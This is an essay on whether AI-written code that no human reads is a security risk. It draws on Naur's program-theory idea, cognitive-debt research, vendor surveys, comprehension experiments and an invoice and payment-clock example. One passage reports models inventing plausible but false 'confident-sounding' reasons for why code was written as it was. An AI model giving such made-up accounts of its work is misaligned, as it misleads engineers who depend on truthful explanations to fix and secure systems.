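# AI-generated code that no human reads: is the loss of understanding a security risk in itself?

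## What unread code is and why it might be a security matter

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as "let customers download their invoices". The agent searches the existing files, edits some and adds others, runs the program, and edits again if it gets an error. When the program runs and the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a person or an automated system must approve before they merge into the team's shared code.

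Until recently, a second developer usually read a pull request before it was merged. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that this worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it, and the team learned how its system fitted together along the way. An agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta the amount of code in each change rose 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, with agents behind more than 80% of the growth. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting for review.

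Some teams now read less of their code, and a few have stopped reading it. Unread code is code that no human has read closely enough to explain, whether or not anyone tested it or a model reviewed it. By this definition, a company that installs an open-source library without reading it is not running unread code, provided the library's maintainers understand it. With unread code, there is no such person to ask. Anyone could open the source, but in practice the system is a black box whose owners know only its inputs and outputs.

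### What people read and what they skip

Teams that use coding agents follow roughly four practices.

Some teams read every line. This is the traditional rule, and it is still common as a formal policy. A 2026 report by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, found that 57% of organisations require manual human review of all AI-generated code.

Others read only the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as logins, payments and anything that deletes data, and rely on other checks for the rest.

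A third group reads only the specifications and the tests, not the code. Its members argue over what the software must do and how to check that it does it. StrongDM, which sells access-control software, even forbids human review of code.

Some people read none of the code. This was the original meaning of "vibe coding", a phrase that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change without looking at it and pasting error messages back in until they went away, and he mostly had throwaway weekend projects in mind. People now use the phrase for nearly any programming with AI, including careful work, so it rarely helps to distinguish the four practices.

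A reviewer can look at every line of code without reading it in the sense defined above. They can scroll through nine hundred tidy lines, find nothing odd, approve the change, and be unable to explain the next day how any of it works.

### The vocabulary, with an invoice

A specification states what the software must do, in plain language or in a formal notation. For the invoice task, it might be one sentence: "A logged-in customer can download an invoice as a PDF." A test runs part of the program and checks the result. For example, a test might log in as a customer called Anna, request invoice 1041, and check that the total is 80 euros. The test oracle is whatever determines that 80 is the right answer. Here it's a number that somebody typed into the test, but it could be a person, an older version of the program or another model.

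Suppose the agent's code fetches any invoice the browser requests by number, without checking whose it is. Anna's test passes, but she can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read a stranger's invoice. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can exploit to see, change or break things they have no right to access.

The code does everything in the one-sentence specification, but it breaks a non-functional requirement, meaning a demand on how software behaves rather than on what it computes. Security, speed, reliability and ease of change are all non-functional requirements. Nobody wrote down that customers may see only their own invoices, most likely because it seemed too obvious.

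In code review, someone, normally not the author, reads a change before it merges. A reviewer who knows the shop would have a fair chance of noticing the missing check. A model doing the same job (machine review) might notice it too. A better test might also expose it, if Anna requests Bert's invoice and the expected result is a refusal. The two sides disagree mainly about which of these a company can rely on, and whether it can do without the human reader.

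### How common unread code is

Two figures come up again and again in this debate, and they measure different things.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much of it humans read before merging. Similarly, according to LeadDev, Spotify co-CEO Gustav Söderström said in February 2026 that the company's top developers had not written a line of code since December, but they may still have read a great deal of code.

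The second figure is the share of teams that have merged AI-generated code or tests they did not fully understand. TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026), a press release for the company's yearly report on software quality, puts it at 81%. Among developers, it was 93%. Accounts of this finding often omit "or tests", including the company's own headline and Cawley's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026).

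The 81% figure deserves a fair amount of skepticism. TestMu AI sells testing tools, and its chief executive concludes from the study that companies should have an independent system validate whatever AI produces. The release doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. ap Verlag's *81 Prozent liefern Code aus, den sie nicht verstehen*, a German trade account of the study, adds that the survey ran from late July to early October 2026 among testers, developers and quality managers in TestMu AI's own community. It warns against applying the results to the whole industry.

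"Have merged" also covers a wide range of frequencies. According to ap Verlag, 19% of the teams merge such output regularly and another 33% occasionally. The other 29% counted as having merged it do so more rarely, perhaps only for a single test. A more accurate headline would be "About half of the teams in one vendor's community do this at least now and then." There is also no baseline for comparison, and many developers would probably admit to having merged a colleague's code without fully understanding it.

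Among teams where a person signs off every AI-generated test, the share that had merged something they did not fully understand was also 81%, so the sign-off seems to have made no difference. Teams where AI writes more than half of the code reported rising defects less often than teams where it writes less. Teams with separate automated tests that run on each change also reported them less often than teams that mainly hand finished code to a quality department (38% against 49%). These results are self-reported and correlational, but they give little reason to think that more AI code means more trouble regardless of how it is checked.

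*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a later survey that deals more directly with reading. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, a question that provides its own baseline. Inc. Russia reports from the same study that 82% said people still review most or all AI code by hand, but 58% said they grasp only its general intent, and 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the last two figures come from one question, at most 31% read more closely than that. Much of the code that people "review by hand" would then count as unread, since nobody can explain code if they know only its general intent.

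Other surveys suggest the same, though less precisely. Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, asked over 1,100 professional developers and found that 48% always verify AI-generated code before committing it, while 96% do not fully trust it. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported this as nearly half of developers not checking the code, but people who don't always verify may still do so most of the time, and verifying may mean running tests rather than reading the code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) covers a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which most teams at US technology companies said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

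Each of these vendors sells a remedy for the problem its survey found, and none of them directly measured how much code goes unread. *Write-Only Code*, an essay on the website of the software-tools investor Heavybit, proposes measuring "code reading coverage", the fraction of a company's running code that humans have read. Without that measurement, the safest reading of the surveys is that companies using coding agents commonly have code that nobody could explain, but that deliberately reading none of the code is much rarer. Nobody knows how much of the unexplained code is in places where security matters.

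### The argument that it is a security matter

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs like this:

1. If nobody reads the code, nobody holds its program theory. This is the computer scientist Peter Naur's term for the knowledge that people have of why a program is built as it is and how they can safely change it.
2. Without that theory, faults that are new to the model and requirements that nobody stated go unfound, or take long to repair.
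3. Tests do not close the gap.
4. So lack of understanding is a security factor.

The link Premise 1 draws between reading and understanding is less obvious than it looks. Someone who wrote the specification and has questioned the agent about its design may hold a good part of the theory without having opened a file. People can also read code without understanding it, as the LeadDev answers suggest. The argument holds only if not reading leaves people with too little understanding for the work they have to do, a shortfall called cognitive debt.

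In Premise 2, "go unfound" is about how likely a failure is, and "take long to repair" is about how much harm it does once it has begun. The measure used here for that harm is containment time, the time from the start of a failure or attack until its harm stops. Suppose someone is downloading the shop's invoices by the thousand. Engineers who hold the program theory know where the ownership check belongs and what else will break if they add it, while engineers who don't will have to rely on the agent to find a problem it missed the first time. They can also switch off the download page. Quite a lot of containment needs no understanding of the code, although a hospital or a bank can't always switch things off. In TestMu AI's survey, only 13% of teams had a plan for responding to AI errors.

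People disagree about whether the agent will notice what it missed. Kerner reports that 47% of the LeadDev respondents work in organisations that rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. A model that did not think of the ownership check while writing may not think of it while reviewing, and premise 2 depends on such repeated misses happening fairly often.

The argument depends most on premise 3, because hardly anyone proposes to ship code with no checks. In the invoice example, the test that catches the flaw is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Supporters of the argument say that the idea for the test comes from understanding the program. Opponents reply that it can come from a checklist, a specification or a second model.

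Unread code might be a security matter, and not only a quality one, mostly because attackers search for faults deliberately. Users find ordinary bugs by accident, and many bugs are never found. Attackers look in exactly the places that neither the specification nor the tests mention.

Incident figures don't settle whether the loss of understanding is a security risk in itself. According to Help Net Security, the New Relic study found nearly twice as many critical runtime issues in AI-generated code as in peer-reviewed human code, and newly introduced vulnerabilities at roughly three in ten organisations within six months. Because the study compares AI-generated code with human-written code, it doesn't show whether reading the code makes a difference. To test that, one would want to follow AI-generated code of similar difficulty, half of it closely read and half not, for a year or two.

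The opposing view is that reading code is only one way to gain confidence in software, and that there is now too much software for it to be practical. Heavybit compares unread code with servers. Engineers once named their servers and repaired them by hand; in well-run teams today, if somebody logs into a production machine to fix it, the team replaces the machine. By the same logic, code that a human must read before anyone is comfortable with it points to a weakness in the process that made it. Engineers should put their effort into stating what must always hold true, writing tests, and limiting how far a fault can spread. Others would add mathematical proofs and machine review, which isn't affected by boredom. People still answer for the system when it fails, and they may still read the few parts where failure would be intolerable. On this view, a company that insists on human reading gets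 a slow and unreliable check, and may neglect better ones because it relies on that one.

Both sides want controls, but they disagree about whether a person's understanding has to be one of them. The argument's conclusion is that a lack of this understanding is a security factor, which means a property of a system, or of the people who run it, that changes how likely a security failure is or how much harm it does. Examples include an unpatched server, a password that the whole office shares, and a night shift with nobody on call.

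Calling lack of understanding "comparable" to these could mean that it is the same kind of thing, because it also makes failures more likely or more expensive. It could mean that the risk is as large, so that a team that doesn't understand its payment code runs about as much risk as a team with an unpatched server. Or it could mean that it deserves the same treatment, so that someone should measure it, record it in the risk register and pay to reduce it. A company might well accept the first claim and reject the other two, because it thinks the effect is small or that nobody knows how to measure it.

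## What it means to understand a program, and how much is lost

According to Premise 1, if nobody reads the code, nobody holds its program theory. Whether that is true depends on what a program theory is and how people acquire one. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that the program text is secondary. He had seen capable people struggle with large programs even when they had all the documents.

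Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must not only be able to recite that force equals mass times acceleration, but also see that this law applies to both pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases where it applies.

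According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things for which the text and documents alone aren't enough. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, and vice versa. They can explain why each piece is the way it is. And when somebody asks for a change, they can see how it resembles what the program already does and fit it in without damaging the design.

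Suppose the shop with the invoices starts selling to companies, whose employees need to share invoices. A programmer with the theory knows that "customer" and "person who logs in" have meant the same thing until now, and that the ownership check, the refunds and the payment reminders all rely on this. Somebody who has only the text sees a line that compares two numbers, and may well get shared invoices to work but break the refunds.

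Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A second group wanted to extend a good compiler written by a first group, so that it would handle a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored the compiler's existing facilities, although the documents discussed them at length. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

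His other example is about finding faults in a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. A team at the producer, which had worked on the system full time since the design stage, diagnosed faults almost entirely from its own knowledge and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The groups that ran the system at customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's team solved easily.

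On this view, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team has dissolved, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Nobody notices until someone asks for a change and no one can make it intelligently. That may be a nuisance when the change is an ordinary feature, but it is worse when the change is needed to fix a security flaw, because an attacker decides when the fix becomes urgent.

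Naur bases a general law on two stories that he either lived through or heard from people who had, which is thin evidence. He also overstates his conclusion. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, but then describes the attempt as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The milder claim is easier to believe and is enough for the argument about unread code.

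Naur's account also poses a problem for people who want humans to read all the code, though. The second group in the compiler story read the code, and that wasn't enough for them to understand the program. Naur argues that people get the theory by building the program or by working closely with those who built it. If he is right, reading an agent's pull request line by line may not be enough either.

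### Debt in code, in documents and in people

If nobody can have the whole theory of a large system, the useful measure is whether people have enough of it for their current work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt by this measure for both individuals and teams, and includes future work as well.

An individual's debt concerns one person's understanding of one task. Someone may understand the download page well enough to change its colour but not well enough to change who may use it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team's debt as an erosion of shared understanding over time. Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, doesn't expect any one person to understand everything. A team can function well even when every member has large gaps, provided that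 somebody knows how payments work, for example, and the others know whom to ask.

Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, instead measures debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. By that measure, all unread code is debt, and premise 1 is close to true by definition. Under Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, unread code is debt only if somebody will have to understand it, so a script that renames a folder of photos and is then deleted creates none. Their definition seems better because it leaves premise 1 open to test.

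Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from two related kinds of debt. Technical debt comes from shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Intent debt builds up when nobody records a system's goals, limits and reasons. In the invoice shop, five slightly different copies of the same permission check would be technical debt. Having no record of why invoices must stay available after a customer closes their account would be intent debt. It would be cognitive debt if nobody on the team could tell which of the five checks runs when a customer opens an invoice on a phone. An agent could merge the five copies in an afternoon without improving the team's understanding.

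Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for a loss of skill. Kosmyna and colleagues, for example, recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest neural connectivity among those who used ChatGPT. This is a separate problem from not understanding a particular program, because a developer who changes jobs no longer needs to understand the old system but is still affected by any loss of skill.

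Storey's own example, first described in a February 2026 blog post, is a team of students building a product over one semester. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The example is a good illustration, but it can't show that AI was the cause. It concerns a single team of beginners in a hurry who hadn't written down their reasons, and teams like that had the same trouble long before coding agents existed.

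People disagree about whether this kind of debt is hidden. Osmani says it builds up invisibly, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the tests passed. But in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe people who knew they were taking it on. They interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations who build coding agents and related tools, 18 of whom also use such agents in their daily work, and then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000. Another said that a week's commits, once a few hundred lines, now ran to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. A third knew there was a "landmine" in the generated code but felt he had no choice but to carry on.

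Both accounts can be right. People usually know that they haven't read the code, but they are much less likely to know what problems this will cause them, or when.

### Compilers, libraries and inherited code

Developers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand and pasted in answers from the web. If code that its owners don't understand is dangerous, the danger is decades old. Storey accepts most of this objection, but says the gap in understanding can now grow faster and be harder to detect. Comparing an agent's code with three familiar kinds of code that people run without reading shows more precisely how it differs.

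Almost nobody reads a compiler's output. But a programmer who has the theory of the source code knows what the output will do and can make any change they need in the source. They hardly ever need to understand the output itself, so there is no debt.

Third-party libraries are a closer match. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a commentary on Naur, gives the usual defence that developers don't need a mental model of a library's internals if they aren't maintaining it. That's reasonable as long as somebody else maintains it. When a serious flaw turns up, the maintainers know where to look, and everyone else installs the new version. Without maintainers, the library is a dead program in Naur's sense. A company that depends on an abandoned library is in much the same position as one with unread code, except that many other companies may be running the same library and running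 into its faults, while the agent's invoice code has only one user.

Inherited legacy code is the hardest case, because often nobody who wrote it is left. Still, years of use tend to expose its common faults, though not necessarily the ones that only an attacker would look for. According to one article that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, a departing engineer also leaves behind notes, commit messages and chat history, and can perhaps be reached by phone, while the knowledge in an agent's working session disappears when the session ends.

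AI-generated code isn't always less well documented than human code, since a company can save the agent's logs and plenty of legacy code has commit messages that say only "fix". But logs can't show a human reason for a choice if there wasn't one. If a person chose to let a download page fetch any invoice by its number, they had some reason, even a bad one, and a colleague could in principle ask them about it. If an agent did it because nothing in the request told it otherwise, there may never have been a human decision to find out about.

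### Is source code the new assembly language?

People who are relaxed about unread code often compare it to assembly language, a readable form of the instructions a processor carries out. Programmers once wrote and checked these instructions by hand. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed remembered that when compilers arrived, people said they didn't trust them and needed to check the machine code. Most eventually stopped checking, and he expects the same with AI. Another interviewee, with 44 years in the industry, said that nothing had really changed in that time except the choice of abstractions, languages and tools.

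Haldar gives the fullest version of the argument in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, where he writes that an abstraction is a licence to forget. Nobody can build an app while keeping the compiler, the operating system and the physics of the processor in their head. Forgetting the lower layers even makes theory-building possible, because a theory has to fit into a human brain. So people can only be expected to understand the right layer, in enough detail for the decision they are making.

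This seems right, so not every unread line is a failure. But it doesn't show that people can now forget the source code layer too, because the step from a request to source code differs in one important respect from the step from source code to machine instructions.

The rules of a programming language fix what source code means, and a compiler has to produce instructions that behave accordingly. The compiler can determine which register holds an invoice number, but not who is allowed to see the invoice. If the source compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer, the compiled program will too, and if the source leaves that comparison out, the compiler won't add it.

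A coding agent starts from something like "A logged-in customer can download an invoice as a PDF." This leaves open whose invoice it is, what happens if the file is missing, and whether a customer with a closed account can still download one. The agent has to settle all of these to produce working code. Osmani writes that two engineers who implement the same specification will build systems that differ in many observable ways, and neither will be wrong. He adds that a specification detailed enough to rule out the differences would more or less be the program.

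Programmers who stop reading source code lose sight of decisions about customers and invoices, which are what Naur's theory is about. Giving up assembly language was different, because the registers and memory addresses they stopped thinking about mean nothing to the shop's customers.

A model that always gave the same answer to the same request would still have to make decisions that nobody had asked for, so unpredictability isn't the main problem. Critics are right, though, that the same request can produce different code on different days. Lyu and colleagues describe a related problem for teams that build agents. When the company behind the underlying model updates it, the agent behaves differently even though the team has changed nothing.

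Haldar accepts that agents are not compilers yet. He says that in most cases one can't confidently throw the code away and regenerate it from the specification, though for some classes of apps one already can. He doesn't say which, but Simon Willison's practice gives some idea. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, recounts that Willison, a programmer who writes a great deal about working with models, once had a rule never to commit code he couldn't explain to someone else. A little over a year later, he wrote that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production systems. If he asks for routine code that queries a database and returns the results, he knows the agent will get it right.

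Routine code will probably be right most of the time. The invoice download is also routine code that queries a database and returns the result, but to be right it must also check that the invoice belongs to the user requesting it, and that check is not part of the routine. Willison himself was uneasy and wondered whether it was responsible to use such code in production.

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees proposed a more radical version, in which the team does not preserve the code. It keeps the specifications, tests, constraints and infrastructure, and has a model regenerate the program whenever it needs changing. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software. Naur similarly thought that a new team should usually discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, and that this would cost no more than reviving the old one. His reason was that the new team would build a theory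 as it worked, but the team does not do this when a model regenerates the program. How well regeneration can work depends on how much of the program's behavior the specifications and tests determine.

### Borrowing on purpose, and asking the model

Haldar also argues that using the word "debt" prejudges the matter. People take on mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay for it in cash. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product is right to prefer speed to tidy code. People in finance call debt leverage because it magnifies gains as well as losses. Haldar suggests that software teams should ask what leverage they are taking on and whether they understand the risk.

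This argument is persuasive for a prototype. Storey similarly says her students were right to want quick feedback on their ideas. The comparison with a mortgage becomes less apt as the stakes rise. A borrower knows the sum, the interest rate and the date of the last payment, but a team doesn't know the equivalents for its unread code. Some of the harm also falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as the shop's customers if the invoices leak, while the shop gets the benefit of working faster.

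One way to cope with the debt is to hand repairs back to the agent. An interviewee described giving it the bug, asking for an analysis and a fix, and then running the regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Only 53.9% of those surveyed by Lyu and colleagues rated this as effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices they asked about. For regenerating the software, the figure was 67.1%. Most of the other practices, which dealt with other problems, scored above 70%. The respondents build these tools themselves and have reason to be optimistic about them, which makes their lukewarm ratings somewhat more credible.

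A more fundamental reply to Naur is that perhaps nobody needs to keep the theory in their head any more, because a model can explain the code whenever someone asks. *The Tower Keeps Rising*, an essay Lemmer-Webber discusses, observes that teams can keep building this way on code that no human can understand. Its author said he was describing this, not recommending it. Lemmer-Webber objects that the world is filling up with systems nobody understands, and that we don't yet know what it will take to recover.

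A model can often show two of Naur's three abilities on demand. It can say what a piece of code does and which part of the business it deals with, and it can propose changes, many of which will fit. It is weaker at explaining why the code is written as it is. If an engineer asks why the download page looks up invoices by number alone, the model might answer that this keeps links in old emails working, which would be a good reason but may have played no part in how the code came about. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that models invent a "confident-sounding reason" in this way, and considers it worse than admitting ignorance.

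Models can also explain design records that people wrote, which give them a source to work from, but much of what a team knows was never written down. An interviewee of Lyu and colleagues said that he sometimes has to ask a developer why they wrote the code a certain way, and that the model cannot ask.

A model may be able to have a theory of a program. Ryle's criterion is about what someone can do and explain, and it doesn't obviously require a human. Naur assumed that only programmers knew enough about the world to meet it, which was a safe assumption in 1985. But even if a model met it, the company would have the theory only while it had access to that model. A person would also still have to judge whether the model's explanation was true, possibly during an attack. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave which found that people who adopt AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident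 even when the AI is wrong.

### How much people lose

The arguments so far don't show how large the loss is. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tried to measure it in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They note that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey tested people on their own code.

The study's 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice for different types of customer. Each participant wrote one program unaided and another with a chat model, and only read the task description for the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Because everyone went through every condition (a crossover design), differences in ability between participants matter less.

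The participants didn't know a comprehension test was coming. Once they had finished, the experimenter planted errors in the working programs, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, a condition reversed or a number off by one. Each participant then searched for four errors in each of their own two programs and five in a program they had never seen. They had the task description but no other tools.

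| | Self-written | Written with a model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error (statistical estimate) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| False alarms among the marked errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The study's unseen code is the closest match to code no human has read, since an engineer who opens unread code during an incident is also seeing it for the first time. Participants took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in code they had written themselves, and missed a third of the errors instead of about a ninth. (The paper gives the difference as "268% longer" and swaps the two conditions; the correct figure is 168% longer for unseen code.) They also raised false alarms more often, which in a real incident would mean changing lines that were fine.

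The gap between self-written code and code written with a model was much smaller, at 28% more time per error, and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). With the model, participants finished the programming task in 14 and a half minutes on average, against almost 25 without it, and then spent only half a minute longer searching for errors. The model therefore saved time overall, but participants who used it missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%.

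Several things limit how far these numbers apply to unread code in a company. Each task was a single method, a few lines long with one job, so the experiment could hardly test whether people understood how the parts of a system fit together. The model was small, ran locally with its reasoning mode switched off, and was used through a chat window, whereas a coding agent would have written the files itself. Participants could read whatever the model gave them and had to fit it into their programs, so code written with the model was not necessarily unread. Oertel and colleagues say a stronger model could push the result either way, because its code might match what developers expect and be easier to follow, or might need so little correction that they learn less about it.

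Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in code written with the model. Remembering the original helps with an error that somebody adds to a correct program, but not with a flaw that was there from the start. An author who forgot the ownership check remembers the code without one, so the flawed code will look familiar. For flaws of that kind, having written the code may help less than the table suggests.

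How participants used the model seems to have mattered a good deal. They were slower to find errors if more of the model's lines ended up in their program or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts, and slower still if both were true. Oertel and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it fits the interviews, in which ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One of them saw the tests pass and left the rest as a problem for his "future self". The screen recordings show no obvious difference in how participants checked the two kinds of code, so they don't seem to have spent the time they saved on more careful checking.

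Four other experiments, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, had mixed results. Two found a clear loss. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI assistance and some without. Those with assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Osmani gives the scores as 50% with assistance and 67% without, and adds that both groups took roughly the same time. The loss was greatest among those who had let the AI write the code. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent group did substantially worse on questions about what was in their own code and what it was for. This is the only one of the five experiments to test a coding agent directly, but it compares the agent with a chatbot, not with unaided work.

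The other two studies found no overall loss of comprehension. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 participants tasks in an existing code base, and found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, improved their performance but not their comprehension. Participants who often checked their work understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 developers and found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and working without it. However, one group, who let the AI direct their work, did well only while they had its help, and struggled to explain the work or apply it elsewhere. People who cite this study as evidence of the dangers of AI tend to mention that group and leave out the overall result. Both studies were too small to detect a modest loss.

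Psychologists have seen a similar pattern outside programming. In three experiments with 172 people each, Grinschgl and colleagues found that people who handed part of a mental task to an external aid did the task better but remembered less of it in a surprise test. When the researchers told people about the test in advance, the memory loss almost vanished, even though they still had to use the aid. If the same is true of code, developers who expect to explain a change will understand more of it. Rules that require an explanation before merging are based on this idea.

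Premise 1 is too strong. People who work with a model and look at its output build up part of a theory, and some build up nearly as much as they would have alone. The premise is more plausible for people who delegate the whole job and never look, who are the ones producing unread code. Even for them, the evidence is about finding small errors or answering questions soon after the work. Oertel and colleagues call for research on larger systems and on whether the debt builds up over time, and a team's theory of its system depends on both.

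### How teams notice

The evidence on larger systems is mostly anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues gathered 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026. Most were articles by practitioners, eleven were pieces by companies and vendors, and a handful were preprints. The sources agree that a team tends to discover the loss of understanding late, when it needs to change or explain something.

Developers could notice some of the warning signs in themselves. They find it easy to add new features but hard to debug a function that is six months old. They paste error messages into the chat without first guessing the cause. They become vague about how the parts connect when asked to draw the system on a whiteboard. In teams, engineers start to avoid parts of the system that they no longer trust, and questions about the most sensitive areas end up with the same two or three people.

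The sources disagree about whether ordinary performance figures reveal the problem. Osmani writes that nothing companies currently measure will show it, and that the DORA metrics, a widely used set of figures on software delivery, hold steady. Another article in the collection says the debt eventually shows up in longer repair times and a higher rate of changes that cause failures, both of which are DORA metrics. Perhaps the two accounts describe different stages, with good numbers until the first serious incident and worse ones after it, but nobody seems to have checked.

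The sources discuss security mainly in connection with incident response. One warns that developers without an internal understanding of a system can't respond properly to incidents or think through how someone might attack it. Another uses illustrative, not measured, times to contrast a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does".

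The review can't show how common any of this is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no counts. People who blog about AI are more likely than most to be enthusiasts or sceptics, and teams that have no trouble with their unread code have little reason to write about it. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post made the term popular, but this may only mean that people now had a name for something they already knew about.

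## Faults the model has not met before

The first claim in Premise 2 is that faults new to the model go unfound or take long to repair when nobody holds the program theory. PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting this. Many tutorials explain basic SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, so models have learnt to avoid and spot it. Detailed accounts of rare or complicated flaws are much scarcer, so models have less to learn from. However, PentesterLab offers no data, and it sells training in finding such flaws. The article also dates from February 2025, when models were far weaker than today's.

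A fault can also be new to a model even when each part of it is familiar. A model trained on many examples of unreliable clocks and duplicate payments may still miss the connection between the two in a particular program. Such faults are probably more common than kinds of fault that are missing from the training data, and it's less clear that more data would help.

### How a repair goes wrong

The feared sequence starts when a fault appears in software that customers are using. The team pastes the symptoms into the agent and asks for a fix. The agent matches the fault to familiar ones and applies the usual remedy. If the resemblance is superficial, the remedy hides the symptom for a while or moves the problem elsewhere. When the fault comes back, the agent tries again, but the code it has to analyse now includes its own earlier patch. After a few rounds, the program contains more unread code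 than before, and nobody can say which assumption broke.

Suppose the invoice shop has a payment service that sends each charge to a card company. If no reply arrives within a second, the service tries again. The first request may have arrived and only the reply been lost, so the service first checks its own records for a charge to the same order in the past ten minutes. If it finds one, it asks the card company whether that charge went through. Otherwise, it sends a new charge.

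The service runs on a computer whose clock drifts a little, like all clocks. The operating system compares the clock with a time server and corrects it, usually gradually but sometimes in one jump. One afternoon the clock is two seconds fast when Anna pays 80 euros for order 5120.

| Real time | Service's clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14:00:03 | The service records the charge and sends it |
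| 0.5 s | jumps back two seconds | The operating system corrects the clock |
| 1 s | 14:00:02 | No reply has come. The service looks for charges between 13:50:02 and 14:00:02, finds none, and sends 80 euros again |

The first charge is one second in the future according to the corrected clock, so the search misses it and Anna pays 160 euros. The fault occurs only when a retry and a clock correction happen within about a second of each other.

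The payment log shows two successful charges and an ordinary timeout. The log viewer sorts entries by time, so the retry appears above the charge it retried, which is easy to mistake for a quirk of the viewer. The clock correction is in the operating system's log, which the team may not collect.

Two charges a second apart look like a race condition, a very common fault in which two copies of a program handle the same order at once without coordinating. The agent adds the standard remedy, a lock that makes the second copy wait for the first, and a test that sends two requests simultaneously and checks that only one charge results. The test passes. The lock may prevent a real fault, but it doesn't fix Anna's problem, because her two charges ran one after the other. Clock corrections rarely coincide with retries, so weeks go by without a double charge and the team closes the ticket.

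Then Bert pays twice. This time the agent makes the service wait five seconds before a retry, which hides any correction shorter than that and slows down the checkout. After a third complaint, it adds a nightly job that refunds the second of two equal charges to the same customer. The job refunds Anna and Bert, but also everyone who really did buy the same thing twice.

Someone who held the program theory would know that the service recognises duplicates by their time, which works only if later events always have later timestamps. They would ask what happens when the clock moves, and the odd order of the log entries would support their suspicion. The proper repair is to recognise duplicates by a payment number instead of by time. The service assigns the number at checkout and reuses it for every retry, and the card company refuses a number it has already charged. This person would also know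 where else the program relies on timestamps being in order. For example, if the shop limits password guesses by counting failed logins over the past ten minutes, that count may miss some guesses after a clock correction. Two seconds of extra guesses hardly matter, but an attacker who could influence the clock might get many more.

A good agent might well find the cause immediately, since programmers have written for decades about clocks that jump backwards, and the faulty search is only a few lines long. The example shows how the sequence could happen, but it is not evidence of how often it does.

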